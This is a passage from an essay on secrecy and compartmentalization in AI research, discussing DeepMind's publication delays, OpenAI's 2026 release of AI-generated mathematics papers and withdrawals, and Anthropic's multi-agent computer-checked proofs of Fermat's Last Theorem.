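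Google DeepMind's best-known restriction is on sharing research with outsiders. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" generative AI papers for six months and to require more approvals before publication. If AI papers are like the patents that Hegde and colleagues studied, the delay mostly hurts people elsewhere, who start their follow-up work later. DeepMind could also miss corrections from rivals, like the one it made to OpenAI's scaling law.

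Safe Superintelligence goes furthest in hiding from the public. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 to build a safe superhuman AI and sell nothing until it had done so. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that it discouraged employees from naming it in their online profiles and made job candidates put their phones in a signal-blocking container. Investors valued it at $32 billion the following month, although it had released no product. Soares had worried that donors would not support research they could not see, but investors evidently will if the founder is famous enough.

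### OpenAI's mathematics

OpenAI's recent mathematics is the best evidence that a closed company can do exploratory research. The company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems.

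Nobody had known the answers to these problems or which approach would work, so solving them counts as exploratory research. OpenAI solved them with a model that nobody outside the company could use, which is evidence against the view that major discoveries require an open organization.

OpenAI also disclosed how often it had failed, which secretive groups rarely do. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced publishable results on roughly 9 percent. Lockheed has never published such a figure for the Skunk Works.

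The manuscripts are much weaker evidence about compartments. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (an AI model that works through a task on its own). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. An agent working alone has no colleagues that a rule could keep it from talking to. The people who built the model did have colleagues, but OpenAI has not revealed how freely they could talk with each other.

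The results also depended heavily on openness elsewhere. Mathematicians had published the problems, many partial solutions and most of the techniques, and the model had learned from their work. Overholser found a useful theory in a translated book, while a model trained on much of the published literature can do a gatekeeper's job across all of mathematics. But if mathematicians had kept their work secret, the model would have had little to learn from. OpenAI has promised better citations in its future papers.

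### The sign error

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised and expected more errors to turn up.

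One of the withdrawn manuscripts has the date 18 September in its title on OpenAI's website for the papers. The mistake apparently went uncorrected for 18 days inside the company and about one day in public. The quick correction after publication seems to favor openness, though OpenAI's own staff, or the model, may have caught the mistake, and the company had hundreds of other papers to check in those 18 days. At Livermore, the error in the X-ray laser measurements took two years to correct.

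Mathematics is also unusually well suited to closed work, because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI released versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. If Lean accepts a proof, and the theorem is stated correctly, no outside expert has to check it for mistakes. Machine learning has no equivalent, because success on a small model doesn't prove that a method will work on a large one.

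Even after a proof has been checked, mathematicians still have to work out what to do with the result. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called its maths release "the beginning, not the completion", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*. In May 2026 the company had published its model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes further work that this result had already inspired by the summer. OpenAI would have lost much of that work if it had kept the disproof secret, as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography.

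### A thousand agents and a known proof

AI agents can also work in teams, which makes them a better test of how research staff should share information. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in a 129-page argument in 1995. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a larger team of agents produced another computer-checked proof two months later.

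| | September run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Human direction | One researcher | None during the run |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text written by the agents | About 6 billion tokens (word fragments) | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | Just under 2 million |
| Shared record | A platform built for formalizing mathematics | A general-purpose database |

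In November each agent worked on its own virtual computer with no internet access, and a program checked its commands before they ran. But all 1,000 agents shared a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Los Alamos used much the same kind of perimeter security. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, far too many for separate conversations, and the database let each agent find what it needed without knowing whom to ask.

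Sharing information seems to have been essential to the September success. Claude's early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Moving to a platform with a shared map of the proof solved the problem. The map linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so any agent could see which pieces were ready for work. An agent forbidden to see the others' work would have the same difficulty as one that had lost track of it.

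The work was only partly exploratory, because much was known in advance. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who was leading a human effort to formalize the theorem, points out in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the September proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. In November the agents also started with a sketch of the route, 59 intermediate milestones and 47 smaller results that the earlier team had already proved. Dividing a problem into the right pieces is often the hardest part of research, and much of that had been done for them. They could then use Lean to check whether each piece was correct. Like Lockheed's engineers, they had a specification and a reliable test.

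The agents must have made many mathematical choices of their own, though. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of the September proof with the papers behind it and found that some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones, while others used different definitions. Newer work goes beyond known proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics, but this is better evidence of the model's abilities than of how to organize a team.

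### Fewer people who must know

If agents can do the work of a research team, a company may be able to keep a secret among far fewer people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows a training method has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 30 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. If only three people know it and they direct agents that do the rest of the work, the chance falls to about 6 percent, and the agents don't leave to join a rival. The three people can discuss everything, so the company gets most of the protection of compartmentalization without dividing its researchers.

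Small human teams were already achieving a lot before agents became this capable. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* recounts that three researchers spent two months on the final push to prepare a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. But they built on the work of OpenAI's training, scaling and inference teams. A project can depend on many more people than know about it, and those other teams may need to know more when something goes wrong.

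Agents also create security problems. A shared database puts every note and result in one place, so a thief who got in would learn more than from any one employee. The staff who maintain the computers and review the agents' actions may be able to read it too. And if only three people know about a project, nobody else can overhear them in a corridor and offer to help, as Noam Shazeer did with the transformer. Agents might make up for this by searching all of a company's projects for useful connections, but they would need access to every compartment.

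AI agents could at least help to show how much compartments hinder innovation, which is hard to judge from the Skunk Works because nobody can develop the same aircraft twice, once with compartments and once without. A company could give the same unsolved problem to 1,000 agents with a shared database and to another 1,000 in ten groups that can't see each other's work, then repeat the comparison on many problems. The results might not apply to people, who get tired, gossip and change jobs, but they would be the first direct measurement of how compartments affect work on hard research problems. At the speed of the November run, each comparison would take little more than a day.
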